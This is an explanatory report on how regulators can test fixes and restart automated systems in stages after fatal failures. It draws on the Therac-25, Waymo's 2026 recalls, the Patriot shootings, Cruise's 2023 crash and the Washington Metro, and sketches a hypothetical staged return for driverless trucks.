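Accounts since then differ on how far the service in Wuhan has resumed. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, relayed word that people could book the taxis again in three districts. But in November local officials said Apollo Go was running road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a phased return to commercial pilot service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Service has evidently returned to only parts of the city. In Shenzhen, meanwhile,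 Baidu's fully driverless orders grew by about 170% between the second and third quarters of the year.

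## Finding a fix and showing that it works

While a fleet is off the road or restricted, almost everyone involved has a reason to believe in the first plausible fix. The operator is losing money, customers are waiting, and the engineers may have spent weeks on one explanation. So a regulator has to ask for evidence that would look different if the fix didn't work.

### What a convincing fix requires

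Suppose the forklift's maker believes that glare stopped version 14 from detecting the worker, and has written version 16 to fix this. The maker should then do five things.

1. Reproduce the failure on the old version. Engineers replay the recorded images through version 14, or put the same kind of lamp at the end of a test aisle, until it misses people at a rate they can measure. If they can't make version 14 fail, a pass by version 16 means nothing, because version 14 passes too.
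2. Explain the failure well enough to predict it. If glare is the cause, dimming the lamp should reduce the misses, and a bright lamp in a different aisle should produce them.
3. Show that the new version passes under the same conditions, with the same images and hardware, and in enough runs that luck can't explain the result.
4. Test for new faults.
5. Have somebody independent check the work. An outside engineer should choose some of the test scenes, and the maker shouldn't see those beforehand.

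Step 4 is harder with a learned model than with ordinary code. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other scenes, so fixing errors caused by glare may make the model worse at detecting, say, people who are crouching. An average can hide these new errors. If version 14 misses people in 500 of 100,000 recorded scenes and version 16 misses them in 300, version 16 may have fixed 300 scenes and broken 100 that version 14 handled correctly, and somebody needs to look at those 100.

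Sometimes engineers can't complete step 1. They may still have a suspect part and a sensible repair, and the machine may then pass every test, but they don't know whether they have fixed anything.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. Its software followed fixed rules and was far simpler than a learned model. Clinics in Canada and the United States had 11 of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

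The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam into a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could hit the patient almost directly. AECL's previous model had independent hardware to prevent this, but the company left some of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

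#### A repair without a diagnosis

On 26 July 1985 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed a patient. AECL suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure or find anything wrong with the switch, but the company modified the design. In September it told users that its analysis indicated "an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude", which means at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suspect that the figure came from combining the switch's failure rate with those of other safeguards, a calculation that would leave out the software.

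The number also made a later injury harder to trace to the machine. That December, a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital staff considered several causes and X-rayed her heating pad to compare the pattern of its wires with the burn. AECL told them that the machine could not have caused the injury. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault after such a large improvement in safety.

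#### Four days in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up and corrected the entry. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine stopped again in the same way.

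The patient was prescribed 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died from complications of the overdose five months after the treatment.

The center shut the machine down the next day. Two AECL engineers tested it for a day without producing Malfunction 54, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm investigated and ruled that out. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the calibration satisfactory. These were reasonable checks, but nobody had reproduced the failure. The machine went back into service on 7 April.

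On 11 April the same operator made the same correction, and the machine overdosed another man, who died on 1 May.

This time Hager worked through the event with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort they got Malfunction 54 to appear, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. When AECL's engineer tried the next day, he couldn't reproduce it either, until Hager told him to type faster. A day of careful testing by people who typed slowly could never have found the fault. The machine had treated more than 500 patients in Tyler over two years before the first accident there, so a few days without an accident after a restart were no evidence that the fault had been fixed.

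#### What the software was doing

Once the operator had filled in the screen, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. During that time, this part of the program missed changes to the beam type, but another part still read them and moved the turntable. An operator who corrected X-ray to electron quickly enough therefore got the turntable position for electrons and the strong beam for X-rays. The software did not check that the two matched. The beam also saturated the machine's dose detectors, so the screen showed an underdose.

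The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same fault that killed two people in Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students arrived and typed in unusual ways. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to this fault. The Therac-20's hardware circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance there.

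#### Protection against unknown causes

AECL told clinics to disable the cursor key while it worked on a permanent fix, and the machines stayed in use. On 17 January 1987 the Yakima machine overdosed a second patient because of a different fault, which even a perfect repair of the Tyler fault would have left in place. The program counted its passes through a setup routine in a variable that returned to zero on every 256th pass, and when the variable was zero, the program skipped the check on the turntable's position.

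In February the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that it was "impossible" for his staff to find every way the software could fail. Even if the latest fix worked, he thought other serious faults might remain.

The FDA therefore wanted hardware protection as well as corrected software. A new circuit measured the beam and shut it off after a single pulse if the level was unsafe, whatever the cause. A separate sensor reported the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended that sensor in September 1985, and four more overdoses occurred before AECL agreed to fit it. The recommendation against routine use lasted until August 1987.

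Leveson and Turner attribute three deaths to the overdoses: both men in Tyler and the second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer. The Hamilton patient also died, but of cancer, according to the autopsy. The other two patients were injured but survived.

Hardware of this kind works only when engineers can define the dangerous outcome simply, such as too much radiation in one pulse. A forklift can have an independent bumper that cuts the power on contact, but no simple circuit can decide whether a car on a freeway is in the correct lane.

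### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo had to fix two faults in 2026 before they killed anyone. In both cases its first measures were not enough.

#### Floods

On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo taxi in San Antonio detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. On 6 May it filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles, set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In the filing, Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

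The restriction depended on predicting where the water would be. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. The company had expected to fix the software without interrupting service, but it then paused service in Dallas and five other cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

#### Freeway construction zones

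The second fault led Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes, where people may be working on foot.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into Phoenix construction zones in six incidents; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
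| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 29 July | Waymo announces the return of public freeway rides, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
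| 20 November | Waymo announces another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The events up to June come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The date of the public return is from Alvarez's *Waymo is bringing freeway routes back, starting with Phoenix* (2026), and the autumn incidents are from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

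Waymo said its cars had failed to recognize the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June software was meant to recognize the zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

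These changes fit the explanation. But the filing includes no test results, such as how often the old and new versions entered the same closure, and its field for the cause is blank. The "and/or" between Waymo's two explanations suggests that the company had not fully established whether one or both applied.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Three cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, but KQED's account fits 9 November better.

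The recurrences show that the June fix was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the share of closed lanes that the cars entered. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after the update.

Waymo said that none of the recent incidents involved a collision or an injury, and that it was working with officials to return to freeways. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and it suspended them in all five. Sataua reported that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes, and its driverless cars stayed off freeways but still served ordinary streets. A separate recall announced the same day covered cars that didn't stay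 stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before filing.

Keeping the cars off freeways resembles the Therac-25's shutdown circuit in one respect: it protects road workers whichever explanation is right.

### Why road miles cannot prove a fix

A company might offer to prove its fix by driving until the record speaks for itself. For deaths, this takes far too long.

The company could use the US rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard. It would then want to show, with 95% confidence, that its new version has a lower rate, and it would hope to do so without a single death.

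1. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the expected number of deaths in m miles is r × m. Under the Poisson model, the chance of seeing none is e^−rm.
2. To rule out a rate of r, the company has to drive until a clean record would be very unlikely at that rate. At 95% confidence, this means e^−rm = 0.05, so rm = 2.996.
3. With r at 1.2 per 100 million, m = 2.996 × 100 million ÷ 1.2, or about 250 million miles.

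In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Any death during those miles increases the number required. The last column below assumes a fleet that drives a million miles a week.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 4.8 years |
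| 1 | 395 million | 7.6 years |
| 2 | 525 million | 10 years |

Good software can easily fail this test. A new version that is twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. A version three times as dangerous as human drivers would average nine deaths over the same distance. Somebody would stop the fleet long before the ninth death, but the test would reveal the danger only after people had been killed.

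Waymo has driven a similar distance. According to Sataua, the company says its cars, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than comparable human drivers. This is substantial evidence about the service as a whole. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out that the software and the cars keep changing, so the record may not describe today's technology.

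The company has to prove that the part of the software it changed works, and only miles driven after it installs the fix count toward that. Earlier miles are still useful for judging the whole car, since most of the software may be unchanged. A fleet that gets new software every few weeks will never drive 250 million miles on one version. Miles on city streets also provide little evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

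Road driving is more useful for showing that a particular fault has become rarer, if the test counts the situations that can trigger the fault instead of miles. Suppose the old software entered one in every 500 closed lanes it passed. By the same arithmetic, about 1,500 passes without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the new version does better. A large fleet could run this test without waiting for deaths to supply the data, using trained drivers who could take over and correct any entry.

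### Simulation, test tracks and near misses

Since deaths are too rare to count, engineers rely on substitutes.

#### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of construction zones overnight, varying the cones, lighting and traffic each time. Engineers can also use it to test new software in a re-creation of the fatal event, as Uber did after the death in Tempe.

Simulation results are only as good as the simulated world. Glare, rain and wet cones are hard to reproduce as a camera would see them, and simulated drivers may behave more predictably than real ones. The engineers who build the scenes are also likely to leave out whatever they failed to think of when they wrote the software. If the Therac-25's testers had built a simulator, they would probably have simulated an operator who typed slowly, and so missed the fault that fast typing triggered.

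Running the old version first tests whether the simulator reproduces the failure. If version 14 detects the worker every time in the simulated aisle, the simulator is missing whatever caused the death, and version 16's perfect score there doesn't show that the fix works. A developer can also improve its score by tuning the software to one set of scenes, which is another reason to keep some scenes secret.

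#### Test tracks

A track test uses the real cameras, computer and brakes, so it can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as a computer that overheats or brakes that respond late. This is why Thatcham's test with a dummy and a bicycle was more convincing than Volvo's simulation.

Each run on a test track takes time and a crew, so engineers may get dozens of runs there, compared with millions in a simulator. If a car completes twenty runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A dummy on a rail also moves more regularly than a frightened person, and a track has little of the clutter of a real street. Engineers can check the simulator against the track by running the same scene in both and seeing whether the car brakes at the same moment.

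#### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than deaths, so they can show a change within weeks. They may include hard braking, passing too close to someone or entering a closed lane without hitting anything. For example, Waymo's eleven entries into closed lanes over 40 days in autumn were enough to show that the problem persisted, and California could act before a car hit a road worker.

A fix that reduces near misses may not reduce deaths. It could halve the number of hard stops by making the car brake more smoothly, but still not correct the rare failure to detect a pedestrian at all. It could even reduce hard stops by making the car less likely to brake.

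Some near misses also don't appear in the data. A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone may drive through it smoothly and log an ordinary trip. In Tyler, the machine recorded a fatal overdose as an underdose. A company that counts only the events its software flags will therefore undercount the most important perception failures. It also needs other sources, such as reports from road crews and the police, or human review of random video samples.

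### How much proof regulators ask for

In 1987 the FDA approved AECL's plan on the condition that the company submit its final test results and an independent safety analysis. An FDA reviewer then found that the data on the Tyler fault appeared to "prove the exact opposite result", namely that the operator's correction had no effect. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form wrongly, and it agreed to repeat the test. The company's own quality checks had missed the error. The new safety analysis also found four potentially hazardous parts of the machine that the plan didn't cover.

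American vehicle recalls require less at the start. The manufacturer describes its remedy to NHTSA, but the agency doesn't have to approve the fix before the cars use it. NHTSA can investigate later if the problem continues. Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025 to stop them from passing school buses that had their stop signs out. A year later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a summary on The Machine Record, a site that tracks such cases. A growing fleet has driven for a year since the update, so this is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, but a complete fix would have left few incidents or none.

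Releasing a fix before checking that it works gets good fixes onto the road quickly, which saves lives when the old version is still running. It makes less sense when the fleet is already stopped or restricted and the company wants permission to resume, since waiting for proof then mainly costs the company money and inconveniences passengers.

California's freeway restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. The Department of Motor Vehicles could reasonably ask how often the June software entered closed lanes, how often the new version does so on the same closures, and which scenes the new version handles worse. It could also have an outside engineer pick closures that Waymo hasn't used in development. If Waymo can't reproduce the November entries with the June software, the department should treat the cause as unknown, even if the new version looks good.

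## Switching the system back on in stages

A fix that passes its tests still has to go into real machines with people around them. The danger starts as soon as somebody restores the power, because even a machine that hasn't gone anywhere yet can crush the person repairing it.

### Locking the power off

A federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, requires American employers to have workers isolate a machine before servicing it if an unexpected start could injure them. Servicing includes inspection, so the rule can also protect an employee who examines a robot after a death.

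Isolating a machine means physically blocking its energy, for example with a disconnect switch or a valve. Push buttons and selector switches don't count. They only send a signal to the control system, which may be the part that has failed. The work goes in this order:

1. Find out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much, and how to control them.
2. Shut the machine down in an orderly way.
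3. Operate every device that isolates it from its energy sources.
4. Put a lock on each of those devices, marked to identify the worker who put it there.
5. Release or restrain stored energy, such as a raised arm or compressed air.
6. Verify that the machine really has no energy.

Steps 2 and 6 need extra care if the machine is implicated in a death. An orderly shutdown can delete temporary files. Workers often check that the machine is isolated from power by pressing the start button, but if they have missed a power source, the machine will start and change its data. Measuring the voltage avoids that risk.

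Before removing the locks, workers must clear away tools, check that the machine's parts are intact, and make sure everyone is out of the way. Each worker then removes their own lock. The people who work around the machine must be told that the locks are off before anyone starts it.

Personal locks mean that nobody has to remember who is still inside. If five people are working on a robot, each puts a lock on a shared box or clasp, and the power stays off until all five have come out. If someone goes home and leaves a lock on, the employer may remove it under a written procedure. The employer must first confirm that the worker has left the site and try to contact them, and must make sure they know the lock is gone before they start work again.

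Sometimes workers need power for a test halfway through a repair. The rule lets them clear the area, remove the locks and run the test, but they must then cut the power and lock the machine again before continuing the repair. An examination start-up should follow the same pattern, so that a successful test doesn't leave the machine ready for work.

### Resetting without starting

An emergency stop button gives weaker protection than a lock. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), an international standard, requires an emergency stop to remain in force until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may work on whatever it has stopped. The reset itself must not start the machine, so restarting requires releasing the button and then giving a separate start command.

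The person who releases the button may be at one end of a production line, unable to see a colleague at the other end. Requiring a separate action to restart the machine gives people time to check. Under the ISO standard, the instructions should also call for an inspection of the machine before anyone resets it. A note in the standard adds that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so nobody should rely on it when climbing into a machine.

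This matters more for autonomous machines because they can start without anyone at the machine pressing a button. One may start when a new job arrives over the network or when a sensor signals that the path is clear.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, most of it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, which are small jobs that a worker may be tempted to do without locking the robot off first.

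One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. Another had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine it served ran through its automatic cycle.

The count of 41 deaths is rough. Layne searched short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each case by hand. Winfield and colleagues cited 61 deaths for a slightly shorter period, so the total depends heavily on what researchers count as a robot death. It is also unclear from the data how many of the deaths involved a robot starting unexpectedly rather than someone entering the path of one that was already running.

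Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in Ohio alone, although 85% involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. In one case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

### The Patriot launchers in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a safeguard added after one mistaken shooting failed to prevent another. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

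During the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for that classification were far too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault the aircrew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

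Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any more shots, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The launchers could not fire on standby, but the system stayed in automatic mode.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

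This broke the principle that a reset must not start the machine. ISO wrote its standard for machinery, but missile batteries are directly comparable. Putting the launchers on standby was the emergency stop, and bringing them to ready was the reset. Firing should then have required a separate decision. In automatic mode, the system was already set to fire, and only standby prevented it. The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

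The official account differs from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered two missiles launched, which sounds like a deliberate order to fire. Hawley was writing 14 years later, but he had led the Army laboratory's work on the shootings and knew the technical findings, while the summary didn't explain how the mistake happened. The two accounts may describe the same order, since an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in these incidents.

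It would have been safer to switch the batteries to semi-automatic before bringing the launchers to ready, so that somebody still had to authorize the shot. But Hawley says ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each engagement by hand, and a large attack could overwhelm a crew that tried. The software could instead have warned the officer that a target was waiting and that a ready launcher would fire at it.

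After White's death the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. In Hawley's view this took Patriot out of combat, because approval would often have come too late. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 of them. But there were also few real targets. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US batteries fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. Before switching a system like this back to automatic, a commander needs to know how many harmless objects it will encounter for each real threat.

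The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees, but warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army changed its training and procedures, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Cruise after October 2023

A driverless car can also restart dangerously by itself. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The software had not confirmed that nobody was under the car before carrying out the maneuver, which is usually safer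 than blocking a lane.

At meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise staff tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging, according to a law firm Cruise later hired to review its conduct. The company's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless cars in other states two days later. In November it also stopped supervised and manual driving, and recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them still after a similar crash.

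Cruise began its return in April 2024 in Phoenix, where people drove the cars by hand to update maps and gather road data. In May, it switched the automated system back on there with a safety driver behind the wheel, and it later extended its testing to Texas. In September, it brought a few cars back to the San Francisco Bay Area, again starting with manual driving.

It was sensible to start with manual driving and then move to supervised driving. Manual driving can reveal problems with maps and sensors while a person controls the car, and supervised driving tests the software with someone ready to take over. But the public had no figures for judging when the cars were ready for the next step.

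Cruise never resumed driverless service. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. In December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The restart therefore ended for commercial reasons, and nobody knows whether the cars would have passed a test for driving alone.

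The false report did more damage to Cruise's restart than the software fault, which the company had an update for within weeks. A regulator deciding on the next stage relies mostly on the company's own data, and it can't trust that data if the company has already hidden the worst part of a crash. The regulator should get the raw recordings directly, not a presentation about them.

### The Washington Metro's return to automatic driving

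On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The automation followed fixed rules and was not AI. Electrical circuits in the track detected each train and set the speed of the train behind it. One circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the system set the approaching train's target speed to 55 mph. The approaching train's operator applied the emergency brake too late and was among the dead.

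The circuit failed after workers had replaced part of it, five days before the collision, and returned it to service. The NTSB found that Metro had developed a better test for such circuits after two near-collisions in 2005, but had not made sure its staff used it.

Metro switched its trains to manual driving after the collision. This gave only limited protection, because the same circuits still set the speed limits shown to the operators. The change mainly added a person who might see a stopped train in time. Manual driving also had its own risks, since operators sometimes passed red signals.

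Metro replaced the suspect circuit equipment over the following years and briefly brought back automatic driving for some Red Line trains in the mid-2010s. The lasting return came much later, after Metro had tested trains without passengers and trained its operators. Metro also needed the agreement of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent body that oversees the railway.

| Date | Lines returning to automatic driving |
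|---|---|
| December 2024 | Red |
| May 2025 | Green and Yellow |
| June 2025 | Blue, Orange and Silver |

Operators stayed in the cabs to watch the track and take over if necessary.

Switching the system back on for one group of lines at a time limited the number of passengers exposed to any new fault. It also suited the track layout, because the Red Line has its own tracks, while the lines within each of the other groups share much of theirs. The five months between the first two steps gave Metro time to find problems on the Red Line before continuing.

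Fifteen years of manual driving is harder to defend. A few months made sense while nobody knew how many circuits were faulty. But Metro adopted the restriction without deciding what would end it, and a temporary restriction with no set end can easily outlast its reason. Someone should have been required to compare the risks of manual and automatic driving again every year or so.

### A staged return for a driverless truck

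Suppose a company runs 60 driverless trucks on freeways. One night, a truck kills a man crouching beside his car on the shoulder to change a tyre. Replay shows that version 7 of the software often treats a crouching person as part of the stopped car, so the truck doesn't slow down or move over. Engineers write version 8 to fix this. The investigators keep the truck from the crash, and the company wants the other 59 back on the road.

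The table lists five hold points. The figures are illustrative, and a "miss" means the software fails to detect a person or respond safely.

| Hold point | Evidence required | Who approves | What is then permitted | What triggers another stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power on | Verified copies of version 7 and the crash data; a written procedure for locking and restarting the trucks | Lead investigator for the evidence; company's head of safety for the procedure | Two trucks on a closed track | A truck moves without a separate start command |
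| 2. Public roads with a crew | Version 7 repeats the failure; version 8 passes 300 track runs and scenes the company hasn't seen; engineers have reviewed any scenes it handles worse | Outside engineer and regulator | 20 trucks, day and night, with two trained people in each cab | A miss; a crew member stops watching the road |
| 3. Driverless by day | 3,000 passes of people beside stopped vehicles without a miss, checked on video | Regulator | Five trucks on one route, in dry weather | A miss; a truck passes too close to someone; staff lose contact with a truck |
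| 4. Driverless at night | 60 days of driverless operation without a trigger; 3,000 night passes by the crewed trucks without a miss | Regulator | 20 trucks on the same route, in dry weather | The same events, by day or night |
| 5. Whole fleet | 90 more days without a trigger; crewed tests in rain and on the other routes; a review of the investigators' latest findings | Regulator | All 59 trucks, on tested routes and in tested weather | The same events; new evidence that the explanation of the death was wrong |

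#### What the numbers can show

Three hundred track runs without a miss rule out a miss rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence. That is good enough for driving with a crew but not for driving alone. Three thousand passes without a miss rule out a rate above about one in 1,000. If each of the 20 crewed trucks passes five people beside stopped vehicles every day, the fleet will make 3,000 passes in 30 days.

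The death happened at night, so the company has to count night passes separately. If only 300 of the first 3,000 passes were at night, version 8 could be missing nearly 1% of people in the dark even if it missed no one in those 3,000 passes.

A good fix may also fail the test. If version 8 misses one person in 10,000, there is about a 26% chance of at least one miss in 3,000 passes. The company and the regulator should agree beforehand on what to do after a miss. If the engineers change the software, they should restart the count from zero. If they find that version 8 needs no change, perhaps because mud had covered a camera, the company could fix the camera problem and continue to about 4,750 passes in total. If there are no more misses, the result would still rule out a miss rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence level.

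Running only five driverless trucks for the first 60 days is mainly meant to limit the harm if the system is still unsafe. Five trucks over 60 days make 300 truck-days, compared with more than 21,000 for the whole fleet over a year. A fault that the tests had missed would be unlikely to kill anyone before staff noticed other signs of it.

#### Who watches the trucks

The crewed stage has two people in each cab because one person may stop paying attention, as the death in Tempe showed. Somebody should check the cab video every day. Reviewers who don't work on the software should also examine the road video, including a random sample of footage in which the software reported nothing unusual.

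After any software update, the trucks should go back to hold point 2 unless the outside engineer agrees that the update can't affect how they detect or respond to people. Otherwise, the trucks that reach hold point 5 may be running a version that nobody has tested properly. The company should also keep counting misses after the whole fleet has returned, because Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after a software update meant to keep them out.

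#### Stopping and starting again

A stop order should send each truck to the next safe place to park, and the trucks should stay parked when the regulator lifts the order. If 20 of them still have delivery jobs waiting in their software, lifting a block on the network could send them all onto the freeway at once, much as the Patriot launcher fired when it became ready. The company should therefore cancel every waiting job first. A dispatcher can then check each truck's software version and operating mode, confirm that nobody is working on it, and start it with a separate command.

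Every restriction also needs a review date, perhaps 90 days away, when the regulator must lift it, keep it or tighten it and give reasons. Where no regulator has the power to approve each stage, the company could give an outside engineer a contractual right to refuse approval. But a company can usually end a contract, so it should at least publish the hold points before the first truck moves, so that they are harder to weaken quietly later.

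## Whether the investigation must be finished before restart

Under the plan, the driverless trucks return to the road while investigators are still studying the death. Many people would object. The dead man's family, or a detective worried about evidence, might want every inquiry finished first. A safety engineer might insist on knowing the cause before restart but not mind how a trial ends. Someone who depends on the trucks might think most of them should never have stopped.

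### Finish every investigation first

American mine law comes closest to this position. Its main rule, 30 CFR 50.12 (eCFR, *Notification, Investigation, Preservation of Evidence*), forbids a mine operator to alter an accident site "until completion of all investigations pertaining to the accident". The operator may still do what is necessary to rescue or recover someone, deal with an imminent danger or save mining equipment from destruction. Any other change needs permission from a district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine regulator.

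The state rule in West Virginia Legislature's *Preservation of evidence following accident or disaster* has no permission clause. After a death, once rescuers have removed the victims, nobody may disturb the evidence until the state's mine safety office completes its investigation. The rule doesn't require any other investigation to be finished, whereas the federal phrase "all investigations" could, read literally, include a criminal one.

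The case for waiting is that nobody knows on the first day which evidence will matter, and the company controlling the site may benefit if evidence is lost. In May 2011 a slab of rock fell in a coal mine and broke a mechanic's wrist. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) telephoned an order to stop all activity in the area. The company kept mining where the rock had fallen and destroyed the remaining evidence, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Big Ridge, Inc*. The parties agreed on a penalty of $3,224. One commissioner wrote that until an inspector arrives, MSHA has to rely on an operator that may have "disincentives" to preserve the evidence.

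A full stop also gives the company a reason to help, since it can't resume work until the investigators have what they need.

Section 103(k) of the Mine Act, the main federal law on mine safety, governs the return to work after an accident. An inspector at the mine can issue any order that seems appropriate to keep people safe. The operator then needs approval from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) for its plan to return the affected area to normal. According to MSHA's *Program Policy Manual*, the agency permits rescue and recovery work by repeatedly modifying the order as the work proceeds.

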